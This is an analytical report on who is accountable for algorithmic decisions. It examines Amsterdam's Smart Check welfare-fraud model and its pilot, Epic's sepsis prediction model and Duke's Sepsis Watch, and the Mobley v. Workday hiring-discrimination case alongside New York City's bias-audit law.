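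This worked on the old applications. The share of people wrongly flagged became almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. Lighthouse Reports found the gap for parents later, as the city had not checked for it. De Zwart had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

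### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to openresearch.amsterdam, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers before the pilot | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
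| Original model | Non-Dutch 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men 14% more likely |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Roughly equal | Men still more likely |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch more likely | Women 22% more likely |

The model's bias had reversed, and it now erred in the same direction as the caseworkers. It also flagged far too many people. It flagged 408 applications, or 26 per cent, whereas caseworkers would have flagged about 111 at their usual rate of 7 per cent. These figures are not strictly comparable, because staff checked the model's flags before anyone investigated, but the journalists found that investigations had also increased.

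The gap between the training files and real applicants probably explains the excess. For example, if half of 1,000 applications were faulty, a model that catches 80 per cent of faulty applications and wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound ones would make 400 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. If only 100 were faulty, it would make 80 correct flags and 180 wrong ones. That is 26 per cent of all applications, the same share as in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

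The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause. The correction may have gone too far. The model never saw an applicant's nationality, so reweighting could only change how it treated the 15 inputs, and the team had checked the result against one set of old applications. The same adjustment could easily overcorrect if the new applicants had different circumstances or made different mistakes. Staff also judged which flags were wrong, and their own biases may have affected the count.

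Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot had equal numbers of men and women and about 69 per cent of the flags were wrong, as in the imaginary model, an unbiased model would produce a gap between the sexes of 22 per cent or more about 7 per cent of the time. Lighthouse Reports compared eight characteristics, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap. On the same assumptions, the city would have needed about 3,700 applications to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The reversal on nationality is harder to attribute to chance, because Lighthouse Reports describes that gap as substantial.

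Accounts also differ on whether the model found faulty applications more reliably than caseworkers. The journalists found hardly any improvement. Çapkurt and openresearch.amsterdam, both relying on the city's evaluation, report that the model did better, and openresearch.amsterdam adds that it raised fewer false alarms. This is difficult to resolve because the model made the first selection during the pilot, so the city had no caseworkers' selection from the same period to compare it with. A better test would have had caseworkers screen the same 1,582 applications without seeing the scores.

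### The decision to stop

De Koning said the team could not "definitely" show that the model did not discriminate. He and his colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. At the pilot's pace, they would have received roughly 3,800 or more applications in that time, probably enough to determine whether the model discriminated between men and women if they had left it unchanged.

Groot Wassink decided to stop the pilot. In early November 2023, de Zwart had recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Groot Wassink told the city council of his decision later that month. In a letter of 23 January 2024, he explained that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". The council agreed with him on 17 April.

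Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the question is how much is acceptable. The caseworkers would have failed Groot Wassink's test too. Limits set before the pilot, such as a maximum gap between groups and a minimum number of applications, would have given him a firmer basis for his decision and made that decision easier to challenge.

Groot Wassink had the authority to stop the model, but the city's rules did not yet require the whole executive, the mayor and aldermen, to approve such a system. Weeks before he announced his decision, the executive promised to require this approval for high-risk algorithms. Its reply to the local audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), contains that promise and another to set clearer rules on who must carry out which bias analysis.

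The city went back to having caseworkers select applications. Berkers, who has since left, called this "a bit like no decision", because the old process was also biased. The city promised a report on caseworkers' bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

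The surviving records are unusually good, but they have gaps. When the city reran its tests for the journalists, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results differed slightly from those it had published. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. It still lists more equal treatment and better selection among the model's advantages, but omits the results of the pilot.

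### Whether the recipients should have prevailed earlier

The case for the city is that its safeguards worked. It tested the model before using it, limited the pilot, measured the results and stopped within months, before many people could be harmed. It also disclosed enough for journalists to find problems the city had missed. Few public bodies have done as much, and without the project the city might never have measured its caseworkers' bias.

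But most of the safeguards had not stopped the model. The data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and Deloitte approved it, and the corrected model passed its bias test on nationality. Only the pilot on real applicants exposed the reversal. The pilot and an alderman willing to act on its results deserve more credit than the whole set of reviews.

The Participation Council's main objection would have applied even to an unbiased model, because such a model would still have intruded on many people who had done nothing wrong. If 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, the pilot's 1,582 would have included about 47, and to find them the city profiled everyone and flagged 408 people. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the model looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud. De Koning thought the members would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the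 group. If so, asking them to help improve the model could not have answered their objection.

A veto for the recipients would also have left caseworkers selecting people unfairly, as Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, readily acknowledged. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, paperwork and its distrust of recipients instead. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

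Choosing between these aims was a political decision, and the city's elected representatives had no chance to make it in time. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt they were being informed rather than asked. A good time to vote on whether the city should profile applicants at all would have been a year earlier, when the Participation Council gave its advice. The team had not yet run its first bias test, and a refusal would have saved part of the roughly €535,000 the city estimates it spent.

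The city council abolished the recipients' own forum, the Participation Council, in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly, according to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The notice does not connect the decision with Smart Check. The rules for a new advisory council bar former members of the Participation Council from joining (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), so the people who advised against Smart Check cannot advise the city on any future model through the new council.

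## A sepsis warning model in American hospitals

Amsterdam built its own model and could change or drop it, whereas hundreds of American hospitals use one that Epic Systems supplied with their electronic records software. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Sepsis contributes to roughly one in three deaths in American hospitals (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Early antibiotics and fluids can save a patient's life, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops.

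### From a score to an alert

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that weights each input and converts the total into a score, in this case from 0 to 100. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record. Epic developed it using data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

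The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold, a warning in the patient's record prompts the nurse or doctor to consider sepsis. A nurse who sees the warning decides whether to call a doctor, who may order blood tests or antibiotics. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the hospital operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

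Epic also chose how to define sepsis in its training data, and that choice caused much of the later trouble. It counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at Michigan Medicine, objects in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals bill inconsistently and clinicians miss some cases. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by prescribing them.

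### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met federal surveillance criteria or had a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure. By this definition, 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent, involved sepsis.

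The model's area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 33 per cent of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83 per cent of the other patients unflagged (its specificity), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model flagged 18 per cent of all stays.

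The raw counts convert to these figures for every 1,000 stays, with rounding:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 774 |

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and seven of every eight alerts were false. At this threshold it classified about 80 per cent of patients correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have been right 93 per cent of the time, because sepsis is rare. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) misreads the area under the curve when it reports that the model classified patients correctly 63 per cent of the time.

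Clinicians had already recognised many of the patients the model flagged. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about 5 per 1,000 stays, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60 per cent of the patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics. The other 40 per cent, about 18 per 1,000 stays, got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

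### Epic's reply

Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning needed before real use. In its view, a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward staff needed a higher one. It also said the model could have helped the 183 patients. The company says in Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021) that the model can identify sepsis up to four hours before a clinician does.

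The complaint about the threshold is weak, because Michigan had adopted a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more sepsis, and the area under the curve does not depend on the threshold. Hospitals could adjust little else. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first version had fixed weights. Epic's argument about the 183 patients is stronger, although staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of them.

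### Alerts that came after the doctor had acted

A warning is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues tested for this using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal definition.

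| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the clinician's first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Scores computed before clinicians acted were no better than chance at predicting sepsis. Part of the drop occurred because a patient's record holds less information early in a stay. For comparison, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, which is consistent with it relying on what doctors had already done. However, orders are an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, since a doctor may order a lactate test for other reasons.

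Results elsewhere varied. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker, according to a study of nine hospitals described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught only about 15 per cent of cases within a six-hour window in two county emergency departments.

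A weak prediction model can still help patients if the right people act on its alerts. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose clinicians could see the alerts received antibiotics sooner and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital. Pharmacists also received the alerts, which may have contributed to these results.

### The revised model

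Epic released a second version in 2022. The company now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it, and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, according to company documents cited in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

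They tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had first trained it on local data. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same patients. The new version's range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. When the model correctly predicted sepsis, it was ahead of clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

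This is a real improvement, though the study probably overstates the model's performance somewhat. The hospitals were already using its alerts, which could have prompted some of the orders that the researchers counted as evidence of sepsis. Their definition also left out patients with untreated sepsis.

To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model would catch 60 per cent of cases. Their results work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 encounters:

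| Health system | Threshold | Sepsis cases | Flagged | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 37 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 62 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 16 cases. The table also omits patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was ready, because Epic considers scores unreliable that early. At Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, so a nurse there should not take the lack of an early alert as reassurance.

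Counting each patient once hides much of the work that alerts create. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local training at three hospitals around Boston, using Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. They found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they counted each prediction during the stay.

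To spare their staff, hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the curve for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later warnings that mattered. Whoever sets the mute therefore affects patients as much as whoever sets the threshold, and somebody should have to justify both settings.

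### Testing on a hospital's own patients

Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine hospitals in the study, tested the revised model before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues report that the software scored patients for nearly six months in 2024 and stored the results without showing them to clinicians. A silent test like this cannot distract clinicians or affect treatment, so it measures the model's performance more accurately than a test of live alerts.

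Epic and the hospital shared responsibility in a new way. Epic set the model's design, inputs and training settings. The hospital matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. If hospital staff had matched an input to the wrong laboratory test, the hospital would have been responsible for explaining the resulting errors, even though it had bought the model.

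The hospital also had to choose a definition of sepsis. Of 198,494 encounters, 5,832 met the definition researchers generally use, but only 2,366 met one based on the federal measure of treatment quality. The model's area under the curve was 0.89 under the first definition and 0.94 under the second. A committee that hears only the 0.94 figure should ask which patients the definition behind it excludes.

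Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them internally. They cite a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues of how American hospitals use and evaluate predictive models.

Hospitals also need to test for bias. After accounting for how common sepsis was in each group, the study of four health systems found no age, sex, racial or ethnic group for which the model performed disproportionately badly. But false alarms can still be distributed very unevenly. Among patients without sepsis in the Boston study, the model flagged about a third of those over 69 and fewer than 1 per cent of those under 34. Nurses on a ward for older people would handle most of those alerts.

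### Who could have found the problem earlier

Epic was in the best position to find the problem. The company chose the billing label, knew that antibiotics were an input and held the development data. It could have repeated its tests with a clinical definition of sepsis and counted only scores from before treatment began. Epic maintains that it hid nothing, because hospital administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems and read the model's accuracy figures on a customer website. That disclosure was useful to customers, but Contagion quotes Singh's objection that the developer alone decides what to measure and report in a confidential information sheet.

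The committee at Michigan had the authority to choose an alert threshold from the range Epic provided, and it chose 6. To choose well, it needed to know how many of its own patients with sepsis each threshold would catch or miss. A domain expert who saw antibiotics in the list of inputs could also have asked whether the alert would arrive too late to help. The published studies name the committee but not its members, so an outsider cannot tell who would be accountable for that choice.

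Local data scientists could have supplied the missing figures quickly. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) explains that the hospital was already routinely calculating and storing the scores, so the researchers in the later study only had to extract and analyse them. With Michigan's roughly 240 sepsis cases a month, the margin of error around an area under the curve of 0.63 is about 0.04 either way, so a single month of silent scoring would probably have shown that the model fell short of even Epic's lowest figure, 0.76. The study that showed this was published in June 2021, more than two years after the scoring began. In an accompanying editorial, doctors from California urged health systems to support data scientists who can do such tests, much as they already support clinicians who adapt national guidelines.

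Nurses and doctors saw the false alarms every day. Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, described a patient with lung disease whose record flagged him as possibly septic two or three times a day, and said the warnings left nurses wondering whether they were failing him. Front-line staff could not see the missed cases in the same way, because the model issues no alert for a patient it misses. Their complaints about false alarms could still have prompted someone to look at the totals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared nurses' reports of excessive alerts with the number of alerts before and during the Covid-19 pandemic.

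No outside forum was asking these questions either. Federal agencies judge hospitals on how they treat sepsis, which gave hospitals a reason to adopt a warning tool, but the software often received little regulatory review, according to MedCity News. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* recounts that Epic faced public criticism and redesigned the model, and that some hospitals switched the alerts off. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic model as one example of an "accountability vacuum", in which the law still applies but nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical system.

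### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own model, Sepsis Watch, and designed the jobs around it at the same time. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a design team of data scientists, statisticians, doctors, nurses and technology managers. Earlier alerts at Duke had exhausted the staff without improving patients' outcomes, so the team decided not to send the new ones to the busy doctors and nurses in the emergency department.

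Duke gave them to its rapid response nurses, who already cared for deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. The work runs as follows:

1. The model updates each emergency patient's risk every hour, and separate software checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets the criteria for sepsis.
2. A rapid response nurse sees every patient on a tablet, with a black card for those who meet the criteria and a red one for those at high risk.
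3. For each black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the senior emergency doctor.
4. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. Nobody goes on the treatment list without the doctor's confirmation.
5. Emergency staff give the treatment, and the nurse tracks whether they complete the steps due within three and six hours.
6. The nurse writes a note in the patient's record, so that the doctor who admits the patient knows what remains to be done.

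Each alert therefore has one person who must pass it on and another who must decide. The note and the stored risk scores give a reviewer much of the record of each decision. The workload was manageable. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that in a department with about 200 visits a day, around 14 patients met the criteria and 7 more were at high risk. Duke also removed an early feature that let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, which avoided the kind of problem that muting caused in the Boston simulation.

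*Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* reports that before launching the model in November 2018, Duke tested it on nearly 40,000 of its own emergency and hospital encounters from earlier that year. Duke also ran the system silently on live data. Because Duke built, tested and used the model itself, there was no outside supplier to blame, but the developers were also less separate from the people checking their work than an American bank would have wanted.

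Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after the launch. The nurses generally trusted the system and thought it had improved care. The doctors were less convinced. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he got a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Duke had included clinicians' actions among the model's inputs because they improved accuracy, so the model could also flag patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

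Doctors also found the phone calls disruptive, and a nurse might wait an hour or two to reach one who was busy with an emergency. Some nurses were reluctant to press a doctor they had never met to start antibiotics. The nurses had a clear duty to call but limited authority if the doctor disagreed. At first, some doctors also feared that the calls could lead to malpractice suits if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis.

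The nurses found ways to make the calls go better, such as mentioning a detail from the patient's record to show they had read it. Several doctors asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had caught. This would have let them judge the model on evidence rather than on the calls they happened to remember.

These were 15 volunteers at one hospital, four of whom had helped design the system. Neither Duke paper shows that the system saved lives. A study of a different sepsis model offers evidence that a similar role for nurses can help. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report that mortality fell after emergency nurses began receiving its alerts and deciding which to pass on. The nurses passed on about 55 per cent, and the patients concerned were more likely to get antibiotics in time. But the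 nurses may have picked out the patients who were most obviously ill, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from their judgement.

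## Mobley v. Workday: the software supplier and the employers who use it

In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected job applicants are suing Workday, a California company that supplies software for scoring applicants, instead of the employers who used the software. Applicants cannot test such software, whereas hospitals could test Epic's sepsis model on their own patients. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. The federal court in San Francisco has ruled that a supplier can be liable for discrimination as an employer's agent. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

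### From application to rejection

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) uses Workday's court filings to describe the three features at issue in the case. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills in a job posting and in a CV, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy.

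This kind of software can end an application in two ways. It can reject someone automatically, for example because she lacks a required licence. It can also rank her so low that nobody reads her application. Suppose 400 people apply, the software rates 60 "strong", and the recruiter has time to read 50 applications. The other 340 have probably been eliminated without anyone deciding against them. Workday says its AI cannot reject an applicant unless the employer plays some part.

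Employers organise hiring differently, but the choices typically fall like this:

| Who | Choices |
|---|---|
| Workday | How each feature works, what data it learns from, what counts as "strong" or "low", how to test for bias |
| Personnel department | Whether to switch a feature on, how to configure it, which fixed requirements to set |
| Hiring manager | What the job posting asks for, whom to interview and hire |
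| Recruiter | Which applications to open, how far to trust the score, whom to reject |

The hiring manager influences the score, perhaps more than she realises. If she adds fashionable software to the posting, Candidate Skills Match will check every CV for it.

### When a supplier is an employer's agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12.55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1.50 a.m. His CV shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could in principle infer his race and age.

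Mobley sued in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In the amended complaint, he gave three reasons why employment law should cover a software company. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces that law, supported all three in a brief.

Lin ruled on them in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). At that stage she had to assume Mobley's factual allegations were true.

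- Employment agency: she rejected this theory. An agency finds workers for employers, but Mobley found the vacancies himself and met Workday's software only when he applied.
- Agent of the employer: she accepted this one. The discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and a supplier can be an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates.
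- Indirect employer: she did not need to decide.

She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it.

Lin used the example of a spreadsheet to explain the limits of an agent's liability. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program played no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do play a part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Many real products fall between these two cases, with the supplier's model and the employer's settings both affecting the score, so it will be hard to decide whether the supplier is an agent.

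Her best argument for the theory was a hypothetical she had put to Workday's lawyer, in which a supplier secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and employers use it without knowing this. The employers have no discriminatory intent, so unless the law covers the supplier, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. A court can address this instance of the problem of many hands by holding that the law does cover the supplier.

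The agent theory does not excuse the employers. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes a lawyer who warns that employers are liable for their vendors' mistakes. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

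### Disparate impact

The surviving federal claims rely on disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group, even if nobody intended that effect. The applicants must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

Suppose an employer's vacancies attract 1,000 people, and the recruiter reads only the applications that the software rates "strong":

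| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Rated "strong" | 180 | 72 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 18% |

The older group's rate is 0.6 times the younger group's (18% ÷ 30%). Under a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, written for race and sex, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap of 12 percentage points, which is more than four times its standard error. But with only 60 younger and 40 older applicants, of whom 18 and 7 were rated "strong", a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in six.

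Causation is harder to prove. The software would not have caused the disparity if the older applicants had applied for more competitive jobs, but it would have if it had failed to match the words they used to describe the same skills. A defendant can also justify a disparity. In an age case it can point to a reasonable factor other than age, but in a race or sex case it must show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business.

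In 2024 Lin thought it plausible that the software had caused Mobley's rejections, because there were so many, from so many industries, and some came in the middle of the night. The applicants have since cited figures that help to assess that inference. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If every application independently had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. But chances differ widely between people, and those with the worst chances tend to send the most applications. Mobley's rejections were therefore a good reason to examine his scores, but were not enough to establish what those scores were.

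### Notice to applicants

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people join by opting in. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants fit that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically.

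Workday replied that nobody fits this description because it makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to the company's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and to the scores from Candidate Skills Match. She left open whether a "good" score counts as a recommendation or only a "strong" one does. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its platform in the period, so notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. That total includes applications its AI never scored, and Lin did not consider the size of the group a reason to withhold notice.

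Her ruling only allows notice to go out. The test at this stage is close to a plausibility standard, and she did not find that discrimination had occurred.

Notifying the applicants was difficult. Workday did not want to reveal its customers' names, and the judge accepted in a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) that disclosure might harm the company. Under the *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025), applicants therefore had to list the employers themselves, and an outside administrator compared their answers with Workday's confidential list of customers who had used the AI features. The applicants' side paid for notice through social media, and no notice appeared on Workday's platform. To join, people had to see an advertisement, remember where they had applied over five years and respond by 7 March 2026, the deadline given by KCCR. More than 15,000 people have joined, but because the process was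 so demanding, that number is a poor measure of how many people the software affected.

### The rulings of 2026

Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination statute's protection from disparate impact covers employees but not job applicants. Lin disagreed in March 2026, HR Dive reports, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could therefore end the age claim on this point after years of litigation.

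On 22 June she let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, even for applicants who lived and sought jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday is directly responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. She also allowed a claim that the software screens people out for signs of illness, such as medical leave. She struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff.

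In September the applicants asked to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which would leave each member to sue alone. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Who made the decision?

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue. Each customer switches the features on, configures them and can ignore the results. The customer's recruiters and hiring managers choose whom to reject. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Workday concludes that a court could judge its role only one job at a time.

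The applicants answer that a supplier can take part in a decision without making it alone. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so it learns to favour people who resemble current employees. Workday disputes this and says its technology uses only job qualifications. Judge Lin has so far agreed with the applicants that the central question, whether the AI disadvantages older people, is common to all of the applicants, even if some recruiters trust the scores more than others.

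Workday is right about who makes the final decision, but that does not establish who influenced the result. In the example above, the recruiter opened 30 per cent of the younger applicants' files and 18 per cent of the older applicants' files. She never chose this pattern and may not know about it.

Workday's newest evidence is more damaging to the applicants. The applicants' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from rejections alone. It does not show that the software had no effect, because employers had rejected most of the people who joined the case, so their accounts cannot show whether the AI changed the rejection rate.

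### The records that would settle it

A court would need to link each applicant's age, score and outcome. The British recruitment example kept the equivalent facts in one decision record, but here they are scattered:

| Record | What it would show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature settings for each employer | Whether the AI could have scored an applicant | Workday |
| Scores | Whether older applicants scored lower | Workday hosts them, but its contracts treat applicant data as the customers' |
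| Age, or a stand-in such as graduation year | Which group each applicant belongs to | Employers and the applicants |
| Recruiters' actions | Whether low scores led to rejection | Employers |
| Training data and model versions | Why scores differ | Workday, including the HiredScore business it bought in 2024 |
| Workday's bias tests | What the company knew | Workday and its lawyers |

In May 2025 Lin expected that Workday could get the scores, since its contracts allow access under a court order. A year later Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that the court-order exception did not give Workday legal control of its customers' data, so she would not order the company to produce it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the customers had told the applicants to ask Workday instead. Workday now argues that the applicants'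 expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained contains no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

Beeler also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied, even though the company tells customers that it tests for bias. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to arrange their testing the same way. That is sensible legal advice, but outsiders can then learn that a test took place without learning the result.

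### New York City's bias audits

New York City makes employers publish some of these results. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and give applicants ten business days' notice of the tool.

The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If the tool selects 40 per cent of white men, the highest rate, and 26 per cent of Black women, the impact ratio for Black women is 26 ÷ 40 = 0.65. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.65 and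 keep using the tool.

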